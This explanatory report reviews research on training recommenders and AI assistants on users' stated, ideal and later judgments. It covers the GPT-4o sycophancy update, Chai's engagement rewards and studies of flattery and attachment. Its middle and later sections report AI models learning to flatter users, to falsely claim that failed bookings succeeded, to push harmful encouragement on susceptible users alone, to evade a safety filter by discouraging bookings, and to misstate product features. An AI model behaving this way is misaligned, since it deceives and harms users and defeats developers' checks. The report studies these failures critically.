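| Values | Says what matters to them in life | A questionnaire, once | A language model labels the values in each post, and the feed promotes posts that match |

### Recommending what people would ideally read

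In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues built two recommenders for news articles. One predicted what a person actually wanted to read, and the other what they would ideally want to read.

For the training data, 898 people looked at 52 social media posts about news articles. They said how likely they were to read each article now and how likely they were to save it for later. They also rated, out of 100, how much they "ACTUALLY" wanted to read it and how much they would "IDEALLY" want to. The researchers set aside ten articles with large gaps between these two ratings. They then trained models to predict each person's two ratings of those ten articles from the person's "read now" and "save for later" answers about the other 42. The predictions were off by about 25 points on average, but the article with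 the highest prediction was among the three the person rated highest at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for a random pick.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants answered the questions about the 42 posts. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to get the article with the highest predicted actual rating, the one with the highest predicted ideal rating, or a random one. The two models often picked the same article, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the models' picks differed. For example, the ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal.

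| Measure | Trained on actual preferences | Trained on ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Expected the recommendation to make them better off (1–7) | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| Felt better off after reading (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
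| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

All these differences were statistically significant. People who got the ideal recommendation enjoyed the article less but felt it did them more good.

Everyone had to read the recommended article, even those who had chosen a random one instead. This kept the ratings from depending on who wanted to read, but on a real platform people who don't click get nothing from an article. If a rating of 1 means no benefit, and people who choose an article benefit as much as the average participant did, the expected benefit per recommendation is almost equal, at 0.52 × 2.20 = 1.14 points for the actual recommender and 0.40 × 2.91 = 1.16 for the ideal one. As with the language lesson and the comedy sketch in the earlier four-video example, the result depends on whether the platform counts benefit per reader or per showing.

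The experiment also didn't compare ideal preferences with revealed ones. Both recommenders learned from ratings, so the "actual" one was trained on what people said they wanted, not on their clicks. The gap between the two recommenders is probably larger than it would be in an ordinary feed, because the researchers chose articles on which actual and ideal ratings differed most. Each person read a single article, so the study can't show whether people would keep using a feed of things they ideally want to read. Participants said they were slightly more likely to return, but nobody observed whether they did.

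Asking what someone would "ideally" want may also lead them to describe a person they admire rather than what they want for themselves. In the training study, people's ideals were more alike than their actual preferences, which hints at this. Recommending everyone the article with the highest average ideal rating would have scored 65 out of 100, and personalized recommendations scored 68. For actual preferences, personalization raised the score more, from 52 to 59. The ideals may be similar because many people want to manage their money better, or because they share an idea of what a sensible adult reads.

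The "better off" ratings can't show whether people want finance tips or only think they should read them, because people who think they should will probably also say the tips left them better off. Kim and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by having people design a feed for somebody else. A platform could instead let people choose today what tomorrow's feed will show, much as participants in the phone experiment set their time limits a day ahead. If someone gives finance tips an ideal rating of 90 but keeps leaving them out of the next day's feed, the rating is a poor guide to what they want.

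### Judging with hindsight

Khambatta and colleagues asked people before they read the article how much better off they expected to be, and afterwards how much better off they felt. Both groups' ratings fell slightly, but the gap between the groups barely changed, from 0.69 points to 0.71, so asking in advance would have favoured the same recommender. People gave the second rating only a few minutes later, though, before they could have acted on a finance tip.

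A platform could show people a few items they saw the day or week before and ask which they are glad to have seen. Engineers can then train a survey prediction model on the answers in the usual way. A news story will be out of date by the time the answer arrives, so the model has to learn from features that carry over to new stories, such as the publisher or headline style.

Judgments made in hindsight also depend on luck. Someone who bought shares on a video's advice and made money will be glad they watched it, however reckless the advice was. Averaging over many viewers removes the luck that differs between them, but if the whole market rose that month, reckless videos will look good to nearly everyone who followed their advice.

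### Questions in the middle of the feed

Barua and colleagues built Compass, a browser extension that collects people's judgments while they watch YouTube Shorts. In their example, an imagined user named Alice types "scientific fun facts" and marks it "See More". A language model expands this into a list of the kinds of video she might mean. Compass then converts the list and a description of each upcoming video into embeddings, which are sets of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar, and measures how close each description is to the list.

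When a video's score is near the threshold for a match, Compass asks Alice whether she wants more like it. If she says yes to a video about human culture, Compass adds that subject to her list. If she watches several game clips and then dislikes one, it offers to create an "Avoid" preference for video games. It also periodically summarizes what she has been watching and suggests new preferences.

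Compass has no access to YouTube's ranking formula. When fewer than 6% of the videos in Alice's feed over 48 hours match one of her "See More" preferences, it searches for matching videos, then watches and likes them in a background tab. YouTube's recommender treats this as Alice's behaviour and learns from it, so her reflective preference reaches the ranking as a simulated revealed preference. If YouTube responds too slowly, Compass inserts matching videos directly into her feed. It also removes videos that match an "Avoid" preference before she sees them.

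Barua and colleagues tested this with 15 people over 10 days, in up to five half-hour sessions each. Eight used Compass, and the other seven used a version that asked no questions in the feed. Those seven could write preferences on a separate page. The software adjusted their feed once for each new preference, and they had to press a button to adjust it again.

| Measure | Compass | Version without in-feed questions |
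|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos matching a "See More" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Feeling of control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 |

The seven people without in-feed questions made one change in total, and one of these people forgot the software existed. Compass users made 92 changes, 73 of them in the feed. Even with so few participants, this is good evidence that people revise their preferences more when they don't have to leave the feed.

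The better match between feed and preferences is harder to attribute to reflection. Compass also ran about 21 background simulations per person, compared with 6 in the other group, and inserted 107 videos. A feed that adjusted itself as often without asking questions might have matched people's original preferences just as well. Refining a preference can also raise the measured match without changing the feed. If 10 of Alice's last 40 videos are science facts and 4 are history, adding history to her list raises the share of matching videos from 25% to 35%. Compass users rated their time as better spent, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A larger study could separate the effects of reflection and automatic adjustment by adding a third group with automatic adjustment and no questions.

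### Preferences that the prompt creates

A tool that helps people work out what they want can also give them preferences they didn't have before. Alice might never have thought of video games as something to avoid if Compass hadn't suggested it just after she disliked a clip. Compass users became less likely to reject its prompts from one session to the next. Barua and colleagues see this as a sign that the suggestions were getting more accurate, but people may also have grown used to agreeing.

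The prompts also influence what people think about, since people naturally answer a question attached to a video by writing about that video. Participants mostly wrote preferences about subjects, such as a television series or restaurants in New York. Few wrote about the pace of the feed or about watching compulsively, although such concerns are a main reason for wanting reflective preferences.

People who know that something bothers them may be wrong about what it is. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) argues that people can report an intuitive choice, such as which plate of nachos looks better, but often can't see how they arrived at it. Someone who asks for fewer cooking videos may in fact dislike the shouting in them. The article therefore recommends that algorithms predict stated preferences along with other things, rather than rely on stated preferences alone.

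Software can introduce further errors when it elaborates on what a person wrote. One test used 408 pairs of preferences and videos from the Compass study. Software that used only the name a person had given a preference scored a relevant video above an irrelevant one 90% of the time. This fell to 84% when a language model first expanded the name into a list. The test somewhat favored the names, because participants judged each video against the name alone. Barua and colleagues kept the lists because people can inspect and correct them.

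A platform can check for invented preferences by making some of its suggestions at random. If people accept "more astronomy" about as often when nothing in their history points to astronomy as when something does, the suggestion is producing much of the agreement. The platform could also ask again a month later, without the suggestion, and see how many people still name the same preference.

### Ranking posts by a person's values

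Values are broader than topics, and a person can state them without thinking about any particular post. Epstein and colleagues used a questionnaire and a language model to compare people's values with the posts X promoted, and the same measurements could also be used to rank a feed. Alexandria, a 2025 project, re-ranks social media feeds in real time using a library of values. Barua and colleagues cite it as one of several tools that let people adjust a feed by choosing from set categories.

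A simple version multiplies the importance a person gives each value by how strongly a post expresses it, then adds up the results:

value score = Σ importance(value) × strength(value in post)

Suppose someone gives caring an importance of 0.6 and tradition 0.1. A post about a neighbour's fundraiser expresses caring at 0.9 and tradition at 0.2, so it scores 0.54 + 0.02 = 0.56. A video of a village parade expresses caring at 0.2 and tradition at 0.9, so it scores 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.21. The platform can score a new post before anyone has clicked on it.

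But this formula doesn't account for how good a post about caring is, or how many fundraisers the person has already seen that day. People may also name the values they admire rather than the ones they live by. A platform could show the same person two sets of posts in random order, one ranked with the value score and one without, and ask which they prefer. If people don't prefer the set ranked with the score, the questionnaire has measured something other than what they want from a feed.

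### Telling the algorithm what you want

Since late 2025, Meta has let people describe what they want in their own words. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced "Your Algorithm", which shows people an AI-written summary of their predicted interests and lets them type in topics they want more or less of. It began with Reels, Instagram's short videos, in December 2025 and covered the whole app by June 2026. Instagram labels posts it recommends because of a chosen topic, for example with "From Running".

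The summary is useful because ranking systems usually store tastes as embeddings, which people can't read. Instagram explains that a language model can now describe a cluster of similar posts in words, so that people can see what the system has inferred and correct it. Older buttons gave the system much less information. Meta (2022) points out that a click on "Show Less" could be about a post's author or its subject.

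Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) describes a different approach on Threads, the company's text-based rival to X. A person writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks to see more or less of a topic, such as podcasts. The request changes their feed for three days. Anyone who reposts the request applies it to their own feed.

In October 2026 Facebook introduced its own "Your algorithm" for its main feed and Reels. People can add and manage topics. After they press "Interested" or "Not interested", the app may ask what they liked or disliked about the post. Meta says recommendations respond within the same session.

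Written instructions can express distinctions that a click can't, such as liking a sport but disliking one of its commentators. How well they work depends on how accurately the system classifies posts. A reporter for Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* added snowboarding to the topics and soon saw a clip labelled "snowboarding" that showed freestyle skiing. Instagram also refused a request to see fewer ads, so the feature doesn't let people control everything in their feed.

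Another problem on Threads is that requests are public. Someone might ask for more posts about climate research partly because their followers will see the request, or repost a friend's request to support a cause. Meta could test for this by letting a random group make requests privately and comparing those requests with public ones.

### When people watch what they asked not to see

Suppose Alice tells a feed to show fewer game clips, then watches one to the end when it appears the next evening. The feed could follow the instruction, treat the viewing as a change of mind, or weigh one against the other. Meta says that Facebook combines people's written requests with its existing information about their tastes, but it doesn't say which takes priority when they conflict.

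If the instruction is just another term in the ranking score, later behaviour can cancel it. Suppose game clips have a predicted-engagement score of 8 and science clips 6, and Alice's instruction takes 3 points off game clips, leaving them at 5. Science now ranks first. But Alice still sees a few game clips, and because she finishes them, their predicted score rises to 10. After the deduction they score 7 and rank above science again. Alice never withdrew her instruction, and if game clips are a guilty pleasure, it has stopped working just when she wanted help avoiding them.

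Trattner (2026) objects to this treatment in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, arguing that a request to pause or remove a topic should hold for a stated period unless the person deliberately changes it, while a softer "show less" can remain adaptive. A complete reset doesn't solve the problem, because after a reset Instagram starts learning again from whatever the person does next. Some controls are also weaker than people might expect. TikTok, for example, says its topic controls don't eliminate a subject entirely.

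An instruction can also last too long. A person who asks for marathon training videos in March may have given up running by June. Three days is a sensible limit for a request about a basketball game, and Meta's *User Control* lists a 30-day option for hiding suggested posts. But neither limit would suit someone who never wants to see diet videos again.

A request to Threads' Dear Algo feature lasts three days, but its effects can last longer. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, told Technology Magazine, in *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, that engaging with a lot of the requested posts should teach the main algorithm to keep showing them. Someone who asks for basketball during the finals and watches plenty of it may therefore keep getting basketball after the request expires. Many people will welcome this, but the feed is then following their behaviour during those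 three days rather than anything they asked for.

If someone starts skipping posts they requested, the platform can't tell from the skips whether the request is out of date or the person is struggling to stick to it. It could ask, "Do you still want more marathon videos?" Trattner also suggests testing controls over time, by checking whether an excluded topic comes back early and whether "show less" reduces how often a topic appears. Researchers could do this with pairs of test accounts that behave identically, where only one account in each pair gives the instruction.

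Trattner notes that the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how people can influence them. The European Commission's voluntary 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further and recommend that feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects.

### The few who use the controls

Cunningham and colleagues report that most platforms at the 2024 workshop on ranking estimated that at most a few percent of users actively use feed controls other than following accounts. A 2022 study found that between 1% and 10% of Twitter users had opted out of the algorithmic feed. Platforms had tried to increase the use of controls with techniques such as prompting people and showing the control on every item, and one platform had increased the use of a control by as much as ten times.

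Defaults matter even more. By Meta's figures, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, while 35% kept them hidden when they had to opt out. This setting affects what a post displays rather than how the feed ranks it, but the figures show how little an untouched setting reveals about what people prefer. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 0.7% would hide the counts whatever the default was, 65% would show them, and the remaining 34% would keep whichever setting they were given, so it would be a mistake to count them as supporters of either option.

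Written instructions could attract more people, since typing "less politics" is easier than searching through menus. But workshop participants doubted that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences. Meta's announcements include no figures for how many people use the new controls.

Low use does no harm when each instruction affects only its author's feed, but it becomes a problem if the platform treats those instructions as evidence of what everyone wants. Suppose 2% of users write instructions and 30% of them ask for less politics, while only 10% of other users would want that. The true share is 10.4%, but a platform that looked only at written requests would estimate 30%. People also use controls strategically, for instance by reporting posts they disagree with so that others won't see them, and some platforms limit the weight given to such actions.

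A platform could find out how unusual the users who volunteer requests are by asking a random sample of users, in the feed, what they would like more or less of. It would still have to correct for people who ignore the question, but many more might answer than would open a settings page. If the sampled users' requests differ greatly from the volunteers', the platform should not use the volunteers' requests to rank other users' feeds.

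## Training assistants on users' immediate reactions

People who use an assistant tell it what they want in every message, which is far more than most users of a feed ever do. But a request doesn't tell the developers whether the answer was any good. They can try to learn that from what the user does next:

| Signal | Kind of preference | What can improve it without a better answer |
|---|---|---|
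| Thumbs up or down | Stated | Agreeing with the user, or hiding a mistake |
| Choice between two answers | Stated | Sounding warmer or more confident |
| Conversation length | Revealed | Leaving something out, so that the user has to ask again |
| Return visits | Revealed | Habit or emotional attachment |

A thumbs-up is a stated preference, but usually one given with little reflection. People tend to press the button just after reading an answer, before they have run the code, followed the medical advice or had the difficult conversation they asked about.

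The assistant can also influence the person who is about to rate it, because it writes each answer for that person. Praise for a business plan puts its author in a good mood, and a confident but wrong explanation of a tax rule leaves the reader believing they have learned something, so both may earn a thumbs-up. The assistant doesn't need to intend this influence, because training strengthens whatever kinds of answer score well.

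### Rewarding replies that keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company's researchers trained directly on engagement. They considered paid raters too slow and expensive, and doubted that raters could easily judge which replies were engaging.

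Their simplest method counts a reply as engaging if the user writes anything after it. In a conversation with ten chatbot replies, the first nine are labeled 1 and the last is labeled 0. A reward model learns to predict these labels. The chatbot then drafts several replies to each message (four in the early tests), and the app shows the one with the highest predicted score. The researchers also tried labels based on star ratings and on whether the user asked for a different reply.

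In A/B tests, the best versions made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. If 10% of new users would otherwise have been active after a month, a 30% rise would bring that to 13%. These effects are far larger than the fractions of a percent that feeds gain from survey answers, but the baseline was a small language model that the researchers had trained on novels, without a reward model.

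Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk for longer because they enjoy it, but their labels don't show whether a user valued a conversation or just couldn't leave it. Session length on a feed has the same problem. Suppose a user mentions at one in the morning that they have an exam the next day. A reply that tells them to go to bed gets a 0 if they do, while one that says the chatbot has a secret to share gets a 1 if it keeps them up until two. A developer could check for this problem by looking at how the reward model scores replies that sensibly end a conversation.

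### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company started withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

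An invented example shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose the main reward is 0.8 for an honest answer and 0.6 for a flattering one, while users' ratings are 0.5 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. The main reward starts with a weight of 1 and users' ratings with a weight of 0.

| Version | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 0.80 | 0.60 |
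| User ratings added with a weight of 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Weight of the main reward cut to 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Both changes | 0.76 | 0.78 |

A team testing either change alone would see the honest answer win. With both changes, training favours the flattering one.

OpenAI's tests before the launch didn't catch the problem. The model generally did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because it gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

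The A/B test was a weak check because it relied on thumbs ratings, choices between answers and usage. An update trained partly on thumbs ratings will tend to score well on them, just as Meta's Reels ranking did well on the survey question it had learned to predict.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early. It also committed to block launches over problems such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Neither post explains how the company would measure long-term satisfaction, and using return visits would have its own problems.

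The posts also give no figures for how much each change contributed. They are good evidence that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, but they don't establish that the thumbs reward alone would have caused the problem.

### Learning which users to mislead

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers train a model on user ratings alone. The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the new version.

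The researchers chose four settings in which they expected the model to learn harmful behaviour. In one, users asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or violence and gave good ratings for encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them. In the other two, it learned to agree with extreme political views and to leave out the risks when someone was unsure whether to try something harmful. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

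Many people in real therapy would prefer a difficult truth, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users giving good ratings for harmful encouragement. These users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give them harmful encouragement and to answer everyone else appropriately. It still did this when the descriptions didn't say that they were gullible.

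Some invented ratings show why training leads to this solution. Suppose the susceptible 2% of users rate encouragement 0.9 and caution 0.3, while the other 98% rate encouragement 0.1 and caution 0.8. Advising caution to everyone gets an average rating of 0.790, encouraging everyone gets 0.116, and encouraging only the susceptible users gets 0.802. Training on ratings rewards this last policy even though it improves on universal caution by only 0.012, and a developer looking at average satisfaction would just see a slightly better model.

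Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored about the same as before, presumably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful answers.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. But they improved the model's scores on the safety tests, which could make a developer wrongly confident that the model was safe.

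The second remedy used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination, which is harder for a filter to recognize as harmful.

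When made to write out its thoughts before answering, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so reading its reasoning would not have been a reliable check.

All the users were simulated, and some of their ratings were unrealistic. For example, undecided users who tried the harmful activity always had a good experience. The experiment therefore shows what training can produce if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do so. The models were also small, though the same kinds of behaviour emerged in other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

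The GPT-4o update has since shown with real users that ratings can push a model towards agreement. It doesn't show that the model singled out vulnerable people, but OpenAI found some cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse. Memory can give a model the kind of personal cues that made targeting possible in the experiment. Paid raters are safer in this respect because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it.

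### Why agreement gets good ratings

Flattery would do less damage to training if people rated flattering responses lower. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested whether they do. The researchers first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

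Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured the effects of such answers. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or said they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds. According to the instructions in the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

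| Effect of the agreeing assistant, compared with the disagreeing one | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Of the people who had read a reply that agreed with them, 50% apologized or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the dispute, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical reply. Yet people rated the agreeing replies 9–15% higher for quality. After discussing their real conflicts, they also trusted the agreeing assistant more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

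A reward model can turn even a slight preference like this into consistent flattery. Suppose 55% of raters prefer a flattering answer and 45% prefer a frank one. By the earlier formula for reward models, the flattering answer scores ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points, higher. If the answers are otherwise equal, a system that always shows the higher-scoring one will flatter everyone, including the 45% who preferred frankness.

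Asking users whether the assistant was biased might not help, because people described the agreeing and disagreeing assistants as "objective" or "fair" about equally often.

A serious limitation of the live chats is that one version always took the user's side and the other always opposed it, even though the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts. Some participants may have been in the right, and could reasonably mark down an assistant that insisted otherwise. The agreeing version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, so the experiment may have measured the effect of adding harsh criticism to a normal assistant more than the effect of adding flattery. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral version, but found that people often took neutral answers as support. The imagined disputes are better evidence that agreement misleads people, because the forum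 had judged the person in those disputes to be in the wrong.

Developers can test for this kind of sycophancy without asking users. They can describe the same dispute to the assistant twice, once from each person's point of view. If the assistant tells both people that they did nothing wrong, its answer depends on who is asking.

### Liking a companion less and wanting it more

All these ratings come from one or a few exchanges, but many people talk to an assistant every day. Psychologists distinguish liking something (enjoying it) from wanting it (feeling driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but in addiction people may enjoy something less while wanting it more.

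*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) looked for this separation among 2,028 British adults, who talked to an assistant for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal calculations to create five versions that were more or less "relationship-seeking", and randomly assigned each person to one. The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while the least was formal and impersonal.

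On a 100-point scale, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more than they had at first. People found the two versions about equally helpful throughout.

Wanting didn't fade in the same way. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Their sadness was about 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose over the month in every group, slightly faster among people using those versions. By the end, these people were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of the warm versions made no measurable difference to loneliness, anxiety, depression or general well-being.

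Liking and wanting diverged, but the evidence for dependency is weaker. The rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people can be sad to lose something without being dependent on it. The researchers also classified 23% of participants as wanting the assistant more while liking it less. That share is hard to interpret by itself, since random variation in ratings would put some people in this group. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is more informative, and implies one extra person with this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

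Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term ratings overestimate how much people will approve of a warm assistant in the long run. Based on their results, a developer who collected ratings only after first conversations would overestimate how much more engaging people find a warm assistant by a factor of almost three. Waiting a month wouldn't have changed which version the developer chose, because people still found the warm versions slightly more engaging. The developer would have to ask about attachment separately to detect that it was growing.

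Moderately warm versions of the assistant were the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while the warmest version put people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little cooler than the version with the largest effects. If so, making such a model slightly warmer would probably raise both its ratings and users' attachment to it.

### Usage targets and advertising

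OpenAI still cared a great deal about usage after the GPT-4o withdrawal. It had aimed for one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 but missed the target, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that in early December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to employees that made ChatGPT the priority and delayed other projects, including advertising. He wanted to improve ChatGPT's personalization, speed, reliability and the range of questions it could handle, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*.

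These are company goals, and a company can want a billion users without rewarding its model for return visits. In *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, ziyunli quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article that gives better evidence about training. People involved in training GPT-4o told the newspaper that much of its popularity came from training on users' choices between two answers, a comparison ChatGPT offered millions of times a day. OpenAI called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. Users may have preferred clearer explanations, which those tests would miss, or a more agreeable manner.

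Some users became very attached to the result. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, Platformer reported a large user backlash, and the company brought the old model back. It then announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it daily, though even 0.1% of 500 million people is half a million. People protested again, partly because they found GPT-4o's successor cold, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). The protests are strong evidence that these people wanted the model, but can't show whether it was good for them.

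Advertising could give an AI company a reason to train its model to prolong conversations, though it wouldn't require this. A subscriber who pays a fixed monthly fee costs more to serve with every extra message, whereas a user who sees advertisements can bring in more money by staying longer. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had considered using ChatGPT's memory of personal details to target advertisements.

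TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* reports that in 2026 OpenAI reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. If such phrases work like cliffhangers in a video feed, removing them could make conversations shorter but better. In that case, a developer that judged the change by conversation length would have rejected it.

### What users notice that paid raters miss

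Users still know things that paid raters don't. A rater may approve of a computer program because it looks right, while the user runs it and finds that it crashes. A rater can't tell that a recommended restaurant closed last year, or that the person asking for a short summary needed it to mention the budget. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and that real use reveals problems its evaluations miss.

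Users also find rare failures. If an assistant makes a certain mistake once in 10,000 answers, raters who check 10,000 answers will see it about once, and may not notice it. If 500 million people each ask one question a week, about 50,000 will get the mistake. Even if only 1% of them press thumbs-down, the developer receives about 500 reports a week. The ratings cost nothing to collect and keep arriving as people find new uses for the assistant. Williams and colleagues add that user ratings can help an assistant adapt to each person's needs.

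User feedback even helped end the GPT-4o episode. OpenAI spent the two days after the release monitoring early use, including what users said about the model. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, although the small group in the A/B test had seemed to like the update.

In that case, people at OpenAI interpreted the feedback before acting on it, whereas a reward based on thumbs ratings is used in training without that step. A developer can keep much of the benefit of the ratings by treating a thumbs-down as a report to investigate. Suppose staff look into 500 thumbs-downs on medical answers and find that 300 of the answers contained errors and 200 were correct but unwelcome. The developer can fix the errors and leave the correct answers alone, whereas a model trained on the raw ratings would learn to avoid both kinds of answer.

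## Training assistants on later or considered judgments

A user may give a thumbs-up to a wrong answer about a tax rule and discover the mistake only when the tax office writes to them. To get better-informed judgments, a developer can wait until users know how the advice turned out before asking them to rate it. It can also write down what it thinks people would endorse on reflection and train the assistant to follow that, or interview people about their values.

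### Rating advice after its consequences

Developers can get a later judgment by asking the user a week afterwards whether the advice worked, but many people won't answer, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. It would also be wrong to let an assistant give people bad medical advice just to learn that they regret taking it.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate the consequences instead. The name stands for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation". They trace the problem with immediate ratings to prediction. The value of advice depends on what happens after the user acts on it, and someone rating it at the end of a conversation has to guess. That guess depends partly on what the assistant has just told them, so the assistant can get a better rating by making them too optimistic. In simplified form:

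immediate rating = Σ P(outcome, given what the user now believes) × value(outcome)

hindsight rating = Σ P(outcome, according to a world model) × value(outcome)

Each sum runs over the possible outcomes of the user's decision. The world model is a separate predictor, in this case another language model. The developer can leave the conversation out of the world model's input so that the assistant's replies can't affect the prediction.

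The main test was a simulated shop. Each round had three products of one type, such as televisions, each with a price and eight features. A language model played a customer who needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution (a very sharp picture). The chatbot could see all the features, but the customer couldn't. The customer asked the chatbot about the products, then chose one or bought nothing.

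For ordinary training, the simulated customer compared two such conversations and picked the one with the better service. For hindsight training, the researchers first told it how each decision had turned out, such as whether the television really had 8K resolution. They used 10,000 of these comparisons to train small Llama models.

They also gave each decision a "true utility". Buying nothing scored 0 and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Any other purchase scored the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying £1,000 for a television when the cheapest suitable one cost £800 scored 0.8.

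During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but true utility fell below zero, so customers would have done better on average by buying nothing. In one example, the chatbot trained this way claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none did. Both satisfaction and true utility rose during its training. Training with hindsight also did better in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice.

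Liang and colleagues then tested the shop chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each person got a shopping requirement, chose questions about products from a short menu, and decided whether to buy. Everyone rated the chatbot, and then buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone then rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

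| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots got almost the same ratings at first. An A/B test based on thumbs ratings would have given a developer little reason to prefer either, though one often led people to buy the wrong thing.

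Hindsight training also slightly reduced sycophancy on a general test, even though the shop training included no examples from that test. The original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the hindsight version 0.667 (lower is better).

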